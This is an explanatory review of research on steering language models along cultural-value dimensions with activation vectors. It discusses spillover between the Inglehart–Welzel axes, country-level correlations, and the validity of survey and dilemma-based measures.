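# Can cultural values be steered separately in language models?

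## What it means to steer one cultural value separately

Steering a language model means changing how it answers without retraining it, either through an instruction in the prompt or by altering the numbers inside the model while it runs. Researchers have begun to steer models along the scales that social scientists use to compare national cultures. For example, someone might want a model's answers to be more secular, so that it is more willing to replace a company's religious holidays with elective ones or to call abortion justifiable. They might not want it to become more tolerant of protest or more trusting of strangers, which are measured on a second scale. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried this with three small models in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. Pushing the answers along one scale also shifted them along the other, typically by more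 than half as much. Adding a written profile of a country reduced the unwanted shift but did not remove it.

A cultural-value dimension is a scale between two opposite poles. Researchers place societies or people on it based on their answers to questions about values. Three frameworks recur in the work on language models.

The Inglehart–Welzel map plots countries on two axes. In the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the horizontal axis from survival to self-expression values. Dang and colleagues use five survey questions for each axis. The vertical-axis questions concern God, obedience in children, abortion, national pride and authority, and the horizontal-axis questions concern security, happiness, homosexuality, petitions and trust. So the person in the example wants the model to move straight up the map.

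Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, described national cultures using several dimensions. The most relevant here is individualism–collectivism, which separates societies where people look after themselves and their close family from those where a wider group comes first.

Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges human values on a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) uses a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. Someone who values achievement also tends to value power, so the circle puts the two close together. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect neighbouring values to move separately. The question is more open for the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which its makers present as distinct dimensions.

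### Layers, activations and directions

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2025) describes how this works. Each token starts as a fixed list of numbers from a lookup table. A stack of layers then rewrites that list, and each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. The word "pride" starts with the same list in "national pride" and "lion pride", but the two lists differ after the later layers. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the three models that Dang and colleagues steered, has 28 layers. A larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, has 40, and each of its activations holds 2,048 numbers.

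After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities of coming next. This lets a researcher skip the written answer altogether. Dang and colleagues present a dilemma, label its two options A and B, and compare the scores of just those two tokens:

$$P = \frac{e^{z_{\text{pos}}}}{e^{z_{\text{pos}}} + e^{z_{\text{neg}}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{pos}}$ is the score of the letter for the secular option, and $z_{\text{neg}}$ is the score of the letter for the traditional one. Equal scores give $P = 0.5$. A one-point lead for the secular option gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88.

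An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one coordinate per number. The difference between two activations is an arrow in that space. The linear representation hypothesis says that many concepts correspond, at least approximately, to such arrows. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which researchers have found one. Given an arrow $u$ of length one and a baseline activation $h_0$, the sign of $u \cdot (h - h_0)$ gives the side of the contrast on which an activation $h$ lies, and the absolute value gives its distance from the baseline along $u$.

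The usual recipe for finding the arrow needs only pairs of texts. Dang and colleagues feed the model the same dilemma twice, once followed by the secular option and once by the traditional option, and record the activations $a^+$ and $a^-$ at a chosen layer. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what the two texts share. Averaging over many dilemmas then washes out most of what is peculiar to each:

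$$v = \text{mean}(a^+ - a^-)$$

The result is a steering vector. While the model works on a new question, the researchers add the vector to its activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ sets how hard they push. A negative $\alpha$ pushes toward the traditional pole.

The individual differences $a^+ - a^-$ can vary widely around their average. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about assistant behaviour and personality, and steering worked more reliably where these differences pointed roughly the same way as their average. On some questions in earlier studies, steering had no effect or moved the answer in the opposite direction, and strong steering can degrade the text. Braun's explanation for unreliable steering is that a single direction often poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. It is therefore safer to treat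 "the secular direction" as a summary of one set of texts at one layer than as a component found in the model.

### Three senses of independence

Steering moves a model's activation, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, in a particular direction. The model's answers can be plotted as a point on the two-dimensional Inglehart–Welzel map. The layers between the intervention and the final answer convert the activation's position into a position on the map.

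People who call two values "independent" in a model may mean any of these:

1. The steering vectors are at right angles. This is a fact about the activation sheet only. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they point the same way.
2. Behaviour changes on one dimension only. Adding the secular vector moves the answers straight up the map. Any sideways movement is spillover.
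3. Every combination of positions is reachable. Some mix of the available interventions takes the model to any chosen point on the map, within reason.

A small invented model shows how these come apart. Let its activation consist of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Secular and traditional texts differ only in $h_1$, so the secular vector is $(1, 0)$. Texts at the two ends of the survival versus self-expression axis differ only in $h_2$, so the self-expression vector is $(0, 1)$. The two are at a perfect right angle. Now suppose the later layers compute the answers like this:

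- secular score = $h_1$
- self-expression score = $0.8\,h_1 + h_2$

Adding the secular vector once raises the secular score by 1 and the self-expression score by 0.8, even though the two steering vectors are perpendicular. This spillover depends on how the later layers use $h_1$ when they answer a question about petitions, which the angle between the vectors doesn't measure.

In this model, the two vectors can still produce any combination of secular and self-expression scores, because adding the secular vector and subtracting 0.8 times the self-expression vector changes only the secular score. This is no longer possible if the later layers instead compute both scores as $h_1 + h_2$. The vectors are still at right angles, but each now raises both scores equally, so any mixture of them also changes both scores by the same amount.

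The vectors also don't need to be at right angles. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are 45 degrees apart. If the secular score is $h_1 - h_2$ and the self-expression score is $h_2$, adding the first vector raises only the secular score, by 1, and adding the second raises only the self-expression score, also by 1.

Svozil states that if two directions are perpendicular, moving an activation along one leaves its projection onto the other unchanged. This does not guarantee that the directions have independent effects inside the model, because later layers may combine the activation's numbers in quite different ways.

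### Right angles in real models

The closest real counterpart to the invented case comes from personality research. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim built steering vectors for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-8B. The vectors were not perpendicular at first. In the same group's earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the agreeableness vector had a cosine of −0.55 with neuroticism and 0.37 with openness. Bhandari and colleagues therefore adjusted the vectors until every pair was exactly perpendicular, then steered again.

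Making the vectors perpendicular did not remove the side effects. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored interview answers for each trait from 1 to 5. With the original vectors in Llama-3-8B, steering openness up rather than down raised openness by 3.1 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. With the perpendicular vectors, the figures were 2.9 and 3.0. For agreeableness, the largest side effect grew from 2.8 to 3.1 points. Fluency also dropped. The earlier paper reports that enforcing right angles substantially weakened steering, but in the later one the intended effects kept most of their strength.

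All these scores come from a single judge model, which may rate warm, curious prose as emotionally stable whether or not steering changed that trait. This could inflate the measured side effects, but it would not explain why straightening the vectors changed them so little.

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found something similar without forcing the vectors to be orthogonal. Yap used a more elaborate method than averaging to build vectors for five habits of an AI agent (autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk-taking and deference) in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. No two vectors had a cosine above 0.086, yet all five mainly changed whether the model acted on its own or asked the user for help. For example, the risk-taking vector moved the autonomy measure by 1.29 standard deviations and the risk-taking measure by only 0.40.

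This evidence is weaker than it looks. It comes from one author, one model and 50 test scenarios per condition. Several of the vectors come from different layers, so the cosines between them mean little. The measures also overlap. Autonomy and deference are the same count with the sign reversed, and risk is measured as a share of all tool calls, which include questions to the user, so it can rise just because the model stops asking them. The fairest comparison is between the risk and tool-use vectors, which Yap took from the same layer. Their cosine is −0.065, but each moved the autonomy measure more than its own.

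*PERSONA* (2026) reports a counter-case, in which personality vectors are close to perpendicular and can also be steered separately. When the researchers held one trait vector fixed and varied another, the cross-effects at several layers were too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence for separate steering comes from this intervention test, and the angles add little to it. Svozil notes that two directions picked at random in a space of $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is roughly 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions. Chance alone would therefore produce near-perpendicular vectors, so finding them is not evidence that a model keeps two traits separate.

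### Why one diagonal is not enough

According to the World Values Survey, populations that become more prosperous and better educated tend to move from the lower left of the map to the upper right, becoming both more secular and more self-expressive. A model that moves along the same diagonal when steered is therefore reproducing a pattern found in real populations.

However, many countries lie well off that line. Several ex-communist societies, including Russia, combine fairly secular values with survival values, and much of Latin America combines traditional values with fairly strong self-expression values. Dang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.474 between the two axes across countries, which means that a country's position on one axis accounts for about 22% of the variation on the other.

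To imitate a country, Dang and colleagues choose the steering strength $\alpha$ that brings the model's position on the map closest to that country's. If steering can move the model only along one line, the model can get no closer to the country than the nearest point on that line. Two countries on opposite sides of the line, one secular with survival values and the other traditional with self-expression values, can share the same nearest point, in which case the model would use the same $\alpha$ and give the same answers for both.

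## How far the dimensions are independent among people

When steering raises a model's secular and self-expression scores together, it helps to know how strongly the two are correlated among people. The correlation across countries depends heavily on which countries are included, and the correlation across individuals may be quite different.

### Building the map

Dang and colleagues give these codes and answer scales for the map's ten questions from the World Values Survey:

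| Axis | Subject of the question | WVS code | Scale | Answer at the secular-rational or self-expression end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Importance of God | F063 | 1 to 10 | Not important |
| Vertical | Qualities children should learn | Y003 | −2 to 2 | Independence over obedience and faith |
| Vertical | Abortion | F120 | 1 to 10 | Justifiable |
| Vertical | National pride | G006 | 1 to 4 | Weak |
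| Vertical | Respect for authority | E018 | 1 to 3 | Less of it |
| Horizontal | Priorities | Y002 | 1 to 3 | Self-expression over security |
| Horizontal | Happiness | A008 | 1 to 4 | Very happy |
| Horizontal | Homosexuality | F118 | 1 to 10 | Justifiable |
| Horizontal | Signing a petition | E025 | 1 to 3 | Has signed or would sign |
| Horizontal | Trust | A165 | 1 to 2 | Most people can be trusted |

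Analysts average each country's answers, which leaves ten numbers per country. Factor analysis then looks for a small set of underlying scores that can reproduce those numbers:

$$z_{ij} \approx \lambda_{j1} f_{i1} + \lambda_{j2} f_{i2}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is country $i$'s average on question $j$, rescaled so that the questions are comparable. The two factor scores, $f_{i1}$ and $f_{i2}$, are the country's coordinates on the map. The loadings $\lambda_{j1}$ and $\lambda_{j2}$ measure how strongly question $j$ reflects each factor. The two factors together account for more than 70% of the differences between countries on these ten questions.

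The averages don't determine which way the axes should point. Turning both axes by 30 degrees and recomputing the loadings would reproduce the same ten numbers equally well. Analysts therefore need a rule for choosing the angle, and the map uses one called varimax. It picks the angle at which each question loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the other (formally, the angle that maximises the variance of the squared loadings). Varimax also keeps the axes at right angles, so the factors stay uncorrelated.

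That last property comes from the method. An analyst who used an "oblique" rotation could describe the same countries with two correlated axes. The empirical finding is that similar dimensions recur. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, report that the two dimensions found in the 1990–91 surveys appeared again in the 1995–98 surveys, which added 23 countries.

### How uncorrelated factors produce correlated countries

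Dang and colleagues suggest that the coupling in models mirrors the country-level correlation of 0.474. But they place models on the map using a varimax factor analysis of country averages, and varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated. A correlation that large is therefore unlikely to come from the factor scores of the countries used to fit the analysis. It could arise in two ordinary ways.

The first is to replace the factor scores with simple indices, for example by averaging the five vertical questions and then the five horizontal ones. Most questions load a little on the "wrong" factor too. Suppose the vertical index works out as $0.8 f_1 + 0.3 f_2$ and the horizontal index as $0.3 f_1 + 0.8 f_2$, where the factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlation between the indices is then

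$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.8}{0.8^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.48}{0.73} \approx 0.66$$

even though the correlation between the factors is zero.

The second is to change the countries. Varimax guarantees uncorrelated factors only for the countries in the analysis, and these change between waves. According to the World Values Survey's *Cultural map changing over time* (2015), its researchers redraw the map for each wave from whatever surveys are available.

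Inglehart and Welzel print coordinates on two dimensions for 64 societies surveyed in 1999–2001. The correlation between the dimensions, calculated from these coordinates, is about 0.09 across all 64 societies. But it is about −0.07 among the 22 that have lived under communist rule (counting East Germany, China and Vietnam) and about 0.62 among the other 42.

So 0.474 is well within the range that different choices of countries can produce. It is not a constant of human psychology that a well-trained model should reproduce.

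### What pulls the axes together and apart

Modernisation theory explains why prosperity should raise countries on both axes. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker, 2000) used three waves of surveys covering 65 societies and found that economic development goes with a shift from absolute norms toward values that are more rational, tolerant, trusting and participatory. Rational values belong to the vertical axis, and tolerance, trust and participation belong to the horizontal one.

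However, in the theory, development has two phases. Inglehart and Welzel connect one set of value changes with industrialisation and another with the rise of a post-industrial, service-based economy. *Human Values and Modernization*, a review of the theory, places the move from religious to secular values in the first phase. A country that has gone through only that phase would be secular without being very self-expressive.

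Wealth is also much more closely linked to self-expression values than to secular values. In Inglehart and Welzel's 64 societies, income per person has a correlation of 0.78 with self-expression values and 0.38 with secular values. If wealth were the only thing connecting the two axes, they would correlate at about $0.78 \times 0.38 \approx 0.30$. The actual correlation is 0.09, so something else must be pushing them in opposite directions.

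Communist rule is the clearest candidate for an influence that moves a country in opposite directions on the two axes. Inglehart and Welzel fitted a regression for each axis, using income, the share of workers in industry or services, years of communist rule and a constant for the country's cultural zone. With the other variables held fixed, an extra $10,000 of income per person goes with a score about 0.6 points higher on the secular axis and 0.3 points higher on the self-expression axis. Forty years of communist rule go with a score about 0.7 points higher on the secular axis but 0.7 points lower on the self-expression axis.

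Older heritage matters too. After adjustment for income, employment and communism, English-speaking countries are 0.72 points more traditional and 0.58 points more self-expressive than expected. Confucian countries are 1.25 points more secular and 0.49 points closer to survival values than expected. Protestant Europe is more secular and more self-expressive than expected, while Islamic and sub-Saharan African societies are more traditional and closer to survival values. With the cultural zones included, the regressions explain 80% of the differences on the traditional-secular axis and 84% on the survival-self-expression axis.

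The regressions make it hard to argue that secular and self-expression values have a fixed tendency to occur together. They don't show that communism or Protestantism caused the values, since wealth, religion and political history are linked, as Inglehart and Welzel acknowledge.

Some of the observed coordinates from 1999–2001 show how far countries can get from the diagonal:

| Society | Traditional (−) to secular-rational (+) | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) |
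|---|---|---|
| **High or low on both** | | |
| Sweden | 1.60 | 2.22 |
| Denmark | 1.11 | 1.96 |
| India | −0.53 | −0.50 |
| Morocco | −1.62 | −1.13 |
| **Traditional and self-expressive** | | |
| Puerto Rico | −2.06 | 1.16 |
| El Salvador | −2.04 | 0.56 |
| Mexico | −1.47 | 0.58 |
| Ireland | −0.92 | 1.27 |
| United States | −0.53 | 1.64 |
| **Secular and survival-oriented** | | |
| Estonia | 1.24 | −1.14 |
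| Bulgaria | 1.15 | −1.52 |
| Russia | 1.08 | −1.86 |
| Ukraine | 0.90 | −1.68 |

Puerto Rico was the most traditional society in the set, yet its self-expression score was about the same as Belgium's. Russia was almost exactly as secular as Denmark, but their self-expression scores differed by nearly four points.

These positions are a quarter of a century old and some countries have certainly moved, but the general shape has lasted. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) identify the outermost countries on a recent map, whose outline encloses all the others: Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. If the two axes really amounted to one, the countries would lie close to a line, and the two at its ends would nearly be enough to enclose the rest.

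Dang and colleagues try to imitate Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. None of these countries is in the secular, survival-oriented corner on the older coordinates.

### Countries and individuals

Everything so far concerns national averages. It doesn't follow that a secular person is likely to be a self-expressive one.

Imagine three countries with three people each, where the first number is a person's secular score and the second a self-expression score:

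- Country A: (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1)
- Country B: (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4)
- Country C: (7, 9), (8, 8), (9, 7)

The country averages are (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8), so their correlation is 1. Within each country, the more secular people are less self-expressive, and the correlation is −1. Across all nine people, the correlation is 0.8.

For countries of equal size, the general rule is that

$$\text{cov}_{\text{everyone}} = \text{cov}_{\text{country averages}} + \text{mean cov}_{\text{within countries}}$$

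and the second term can have any sign. Its weight depends on how much people differ within a country compared with how much countries differ from one another. Abels and colleagues plot individual respondents from Sweden, Japan, Moldova and Ghana, and they spread out far more widely than the national averages do. Suppose, for illustration, that the spread within countries is one and a half times the spread between them on both axes, and that the two scores are unrelated within each country. A country-level correlation of 0.474 would then shrink to $0.474 / (1 + 1.5^2) \approx 0.15$ in the pooled population.

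The individual-level figure can't be inferred from the country-level one. It has to be calculated from respondents' own answers, and it may well differ from place to place. Inglehart and Baker found that members of different religions within one society differ much less in their values than societies do from each other, which suggests that the national component is real. Individuals within a society could still vary widely, because two groups can have similar averages while the people in each disagree a great deal.

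This makes it unclear which human benchmark to use for language models. A model told to answer as "a person from Mexico" could reasonably be compared with the Mexican average or with the range of actual Mexicans, some of whom are secular and distrustful. How strongly the axes are linked may differ between the two comparisons.

### Individualism and its neighbours

Hofstede did not force his dimensions to be uncorrelated, and individualism is correlated with at least two other variables. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) lists the six dimensions of the current framework: power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. In the 40 countries of Hofstede's *Culture's Consequences* (1980), individualism had a correlation of about −0.67 with power distance, the degree to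 which people accept that power is unequally shared, and about 0.82 with national income per person.

Holding income constant weakens the correlation between individualism and power distance to about −0.32. So roughly half of the original correlation seems to arise because rich countries tend both to be individualistic and to dislike hierarchy. The remaining correlation is still large enough that a prompt or vector derived from "individualist" and "collectivist" societies would probably also reflect some attitude to authority.

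Individualism also overlaps with the horizontal axis of the map. The World Values Survey describes that axis as the degree to which people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin, which is very close to what Hofstede means by individualism. If steering a model toward individualism also makes it more self-expressive, the two results may be measurements of the same trait rather than evidence of spillover.

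In *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture* (2018), Beugelsdijk and Welzel combined Hofstede's framework with Inglehart's and arrived at three dimensions: collectivism versus individualism, duty versus joy, and distrust versus trust. Individualism and power distance overlap in the first dimension. Trust, which helps define the horizontal axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, becomes a separate dimension. The number of separate cultural dimensions therefore depends partly on which researchers analyze the data and which survey questions they use.

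### The Schwartz circle

In Schwartz's theory, dependence between values is the main claim. Kovač and colleagues use the version with ten values in four groups:

- openness to change: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism
- self-enhancement: achievement, power
- conservation: security, conformity, tradition
- self-transcendence: universalism, benevolence

Openness to change is opposite conservation on the circle, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. This arrangement is based on motives. Actions that bring someone power often bring achievement too, but they frequently get in the way of treating everyone equally, so power conflicts with universalism.

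An idealised version makes the expected correlations easy to calculate: the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. Schwartz's refined theory has 19 values. Spaced evenly, neighbours would be about 19 degrees apart and correlate at about 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart at 0, and opposite values at −1. The 20-value circle that Abootorabi and colleagues use gives almost the same figure for neighbours. Real correlations are much weaker because questionnaires are noisy. The theory also fixes only the order of the values and not the exact spacing. (These angles describe how people's priorities vary together. They are not angles between steering vectors.)

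Part of the opposition comes from how researchers score the questionnaires. Some people rate everything as important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating before comparing values. Each person's adjusted scores then add up to zero, so one value can rise only if others fall. If the raw ratings of ten values were unrelated and equally variable, this step alone would produce a correlation of $-1/9$, or about −0.11, between every pair. That is too small and too uniform to create the circle, but it can explain why many values fall slightly when one rises, without any psychological cause.

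*Basic Personal Values Constrain and Give Coherence to Political Values*, which draws on data from 15 countries, proposes that the motives behind the circle of personal values also organise eight political values, including free enterprise and law and order. If so, a change in how much someone cares about security should affect their politics in predictable ways.

Schwartz has a separate theory for whole cultures, with seven orientations that he also treats as interdependent. His country-level system and the Inglehart–Welzel one look more alike when one is rotated relative to the other, which is a good reason not to read too much into a framework's choice of axes.

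Schwartz's circle of values gives a standard for judging steering that the Inglehart–Welzel map does not. Raising a model's score for achievement should also raise its score for power, which is next to achievement on the circle, but should not change its score for a value a quarter of the way round.

### Whether the questions mean the same thing everywhere

All of these comparisons assume that a question measures the same thing in each country. A simple way to write down what could go wrong is

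$$y_{jc} = \tau_{jc} + \lambda_{jc} f + \text{noise}$$

where $y_{jc}$ is someone's answer to question $j$ in country $c$, and $f$ is their underlying position on the axis. If the loading $\lambda_{jc}$ differs between countries, the question is a better indicator of the axis in some places than in others. If the starting level $\tau_{jc}$ differs, two people with the same underlying values will give different answers because of where they live. Petitions are an easy example. Where signing one can bring trouble with the police, a very self-expressive person may still say that they would never do it, and their country will look more survival-oriented than it is.

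Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested for this kind of problem and found the value orientations comparable only among a small number of advanced post-industrial democracies. That would make most countries' positions on the map doubtful, including those of the countries in the corners that break the pattern.

Welzel and Inglehart replied the same year in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argued that a measure of societies doesn't need to pass this sort of test, which checks whether answers to the questions correlate among individuals. Answers can fail to correlate within countries while the national averages still correlate strongly with things outside the survey, such as how democratic a country is. In their view, those outside correlations show that the measure is valid.

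The reply seems a reasonable defence of using the map to compare countries. It is much less helpful for placing a single respondent on the map, because it includes the concession that the items may not form a coherent scale for individuals. A language model answering ten questions looks more like a single respondent than a national average, even if its training data came from millions of people.

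Newer evidence also points to differences between countries. Bañez (2026), in *Shared and Divergent Value Structures in Southeast Asia*, ran separate factor analyses for the Philippines, Myanmar, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Indonesia, using the most recent completed wave of the survey. Item loadings varied from country to country, although Bañez found three relatively robust dimensions. The analysis covered a wider set of moral, political and social attitudes than the ten map questions, so it doesn't directly test the two axes. Still, if the attitudes that make up "secular" are related differently in Vietnam and in Denmark, the amount of self-expression that normally accompanies secular values could differ too, and a model imitating both countries would need to reproduce both relationships.

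## Measuring a model's position on a value dimension

Researchers can place a language model on the Inglehart–Welzel map by asking it the ten survey questions and scoring its answers as if they were a country's averages. But models often refuse to answer, stay in the middle of the scale, or change their answers when only the layout of the question changes. The other instruments researchers have tried also have errors, some of which look just like spillover from one value to another.

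### Direct survey questions

Dang and colleagues asked their three small models the questions using two kinds of country prompt. The basic prompt only tells the model that it is a person from a given country. The detailed one adds a name and a profile based on the country's average answers. For example, Minh from Vietnam is very proud of his nationality and would never sign a petition. Llama refused 10% of the questions with the basic prompt and 30% with the detailed one. Qwen answered everything, but 40% of its answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. An earlier version of the work, *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026), reports that those answers did not change with the country prompt.

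A refusal leaves a visible gap in the ten answers. A model that always answers 5 is harder to interpret, because the 5 could be a moderate opinion or a way of avoiding the question, and both would put the model in the same place on the map.

The detailed prompt also contains most of the answers, so asking "Minh" whether he would sign a petition mainly tests whether the model repeats its instructions. And whoever coded the profiles seems to have read the happiness scale backwards. The Danish profile describes a person who is "not very happy", and the Mexican one a person who is "not at all happy". Happiness counts toward self-expression, and Denmark is close to that end of the map, so a model that followed the Danish profile would give a less Danish answer to the happiness question.

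Larger models also refuse some questions. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 questions from the World Values Survey to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, five times each, and counted 14.9% of the responses as refusals. Of the 47 questions that the model validly answered more than once, 40 got the same answer every time.

On most questions, Claude's answers were also more extreme than any surveyed country's average. Pourdavood concludes that no human population holds these positions. That is true of national averages, but disagreement within a country pulls its average toward the middle. An answer of 10 is more extreme than every country's average, even if millions of people in those countries would give it too.

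A model that gives the same answer to the same wording five times may still answer differently when the format changes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 opinion questions to five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects what the question means, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on the same questions. Dang and Masud cite Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) for a similar sensitivity to format.

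This is a serious problem for any claim that a model "has Danish values", but a smaller one for steering experiments, which compare the same model before and after steering. If a layout adds 0.1 to every answer in both cases, the 0.1 cancels out. The layout distorts the measured effect of steering only if steering changes how much the layout shifts the answers.

### Forced-choice scenarios

Dang and colleagues replaced each survey question with a set of concrete dilemmas. In the one about a company's religious holidays, option A supports the elective holidays and option B opposes them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated candidate dilemmas, and the researchers selected 600, split equally among family, workplace and legal settings. They used half to build and tune the steering vectors and half for testing, which leaves about 30 test dilemmas per survey question.

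The model's result on each dilemma is $P$, the probability of the secular or self-expressive option, rather than a written answer. $P$ depends only on the difference $z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}}$ between the scores of the two letters. This removes refusals, because both letters always have a score. It also removes the option of having no preference. When Khan and colleagues added that option, the main findings of an earlier study of model preferences did not replicate. A graded score helps a little, because an indifferent model should have a $P$ near 0.5, but so should a model that hasn't understood the dilemma.

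Models may also favour a letter whatever it stands for. Dang and colleagues therefore randomise which option is A, so that a preference for A doesn't look like a preference for secular values. But letter bias still pulls the average $P$ toward 0.5, even when the order is perfectly balanced. Suppose a model's scores favour the secular option by 1 point and the letter A by 2 points. When the secular option is A, it leads by 3 points and $P$ is 0.95. When it is B, it trails by 1 point and $P$ is 0.27. The average is 0.61, although the secular preference alone would give 0.73. Averaging the score differences before converting them to a probability would recover the 0.73.

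To get from these probabilities to the map, Dang and colleagues average $P$ over the dilemmas for each question and stretch the result to the range of the original survey scale:

$$s_j = \text{min}_j + \bar{P}_j\,(\text{max}_j - \text{min}_j)$$

An average of 0.7 on the abortion dilemmas becomes $1 + 0.7 \times 9 = 7.3$ on the ten-point scale. The factor analysis used for the human data then projects the ten values of $s_j$ onto the two axes as if they were a country's average answers.

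The stretching is the weakest step because it puts two different measures on the same scale. A country's 7.3 is an average opinion about how justifiable abortion is, while a model's 7.3 comes from the probability of an answer letter, averaged over a particular set of dilemmas. A person who rates abortion at 4 might still choose the permissive option in nearly every dilemma if the alternative is harsh enough. How far a model seems to be from Denmark therefore depends partly on how the dilemmas are written. It would be fairer to compare the model with people's answers to the same dilemmas.

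### Testing the scenarios on people

Two human annotators, one from India and one from Vietnam, and Claude Opus 4.7 checked all 300 test dilemmas. A dilemma passed if it matched its topic, favoured neither option and was realistic. Of the 300, 296 passed by majority vote.

That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the annotators' objections overlapped only about as much as chance would predict. All three passed only 239 of the dilemmas, so at least one objected to each of the other 61, but they agreed on a failure in only four. Most objections were about neutrality, for which Claude flagged 25 dilemmas, one person flagged 15 and the other flagged none. The dilemmas are probably not absurd, but the annotators had no shared sense of which ones were slanted.

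Dang and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which 65 Vietnamese respondents answered the ten survey questions and 30 dilemmas, three for each question. If a dilemma about God measures the same thing as the survey question about God, religious respondents should choose the traditional option more often. The researchers tested for such agreement with a regression on individual choices and with a rank correlation between each person's survey answer and their choices in the three matching dilemmas. They corrected both analyses for testing ten questions at once.

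| Survey question | Axis | Rank correlation | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | Vertical | 0.65 | Correlation |
| Respect for authority | Vertical | 0.58 | Correlation |
| Qualities children should learn | Vertical | 0.41 | Correlation |
| Abortion | Vertical | 0.07 | Regression |
| National pride | Vertical | 0.12 | Neither |
| Homosexuality | Horizontal | 0.57 | Both |
| Happiness | Horizontal | 0.20 | Neither |
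| Signing a petition | Horizontal | 0.13 | Neither |
| Priorities (security or self-expression) | Horizontal | −0.11 | Neither |
| Trust | Horizontal | −0.30 | Correlation |

Dang and colleagues report that six of the ten questions were significant in at least one test. The exceptions were national pride, happiness, petition signing and priorities. However, the correlation for trust, one of the six, was negative. Taken at face value, this means that more trusting people were less likely to choose the trusting option.

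The failures are therefore concentrated on the horizontal axis. Four of the five vertical questions have some support, but homosexuality is the only horizontal question whose dilemmas clearly correlate with people's survey answers in the right direction. With 65 people from one country, the test could easily miss a real but modest correlation, possibly including the one for happiness. Still, when Dang and colleagues report that a model has become more self-expressive, most of the self-expression score comes from dilemmas whose meaning is uncertain.

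This could also produce spillover. The researchers explain that their happiness dilemmas make people choose between happiness and duty, whereas the survey only asks how happy they are. Duty is closely tied to authority and obedience, which belong to the vertical axis. If a steering vector makes a model less deferential to authority, it may also make the model choose happiness over duty, and the scoring would count that as movement toward self-expression. Similarly, the national pride dilemmas set nationalism against cosmopolitanism, a choice that plausibly involves tolerance of outsiders as well as pride.

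Even the holiday example is ambiguous. Someone might support elective holidays because religion matters little to them, which is a secular reason, or because they think people should choose for themselves, which is closer to self-expression.

### Hofstede's questionnaire

Studies of individualism often use Hofstede's own instrument, the Values Survey Module. The current version, VSM 2013, measures each of his six dimensions with four questions. The item weights given by Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, lead to these formulas for individualism and power distance:

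$$\text{IDV} = 35(m_{04} - m_{01}) + 35(m_{09} - m_{06}) + C_1$$

$$\text{PDI} = 35(m_{07} - m_{02}) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C_2$$

Each $m$ is a country's average answer to a numbered question, on a scale from 1 to 5. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ only shift all the scores up or down together.

The individualism questions are about an ideal job, and an answer of 1 means "of utmost importance". A country scores high if its people care more about having time for their personal life (01) and doing interesting work (06) than about having job security (04) and a job that family and friends respect (09). Power distance is higher where people care more about having a boss they can respect (02) than about being consulted by their boss (07). It is also higher where people say that subordinates are often afraid to contradict the boss (20) and agree that nobody should have two bosses (23).

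Taking differences between ratings helps when a model calls everything "very important", because the ratings cancel out. But the model then scores zero before the constant is added, which is hard to tell apart from the score of a model with balanced views. This may be one reason why models can look moderate on Hofstede's dimensions. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that model answers for different countries were very close together and near the middle on almost every dimension.

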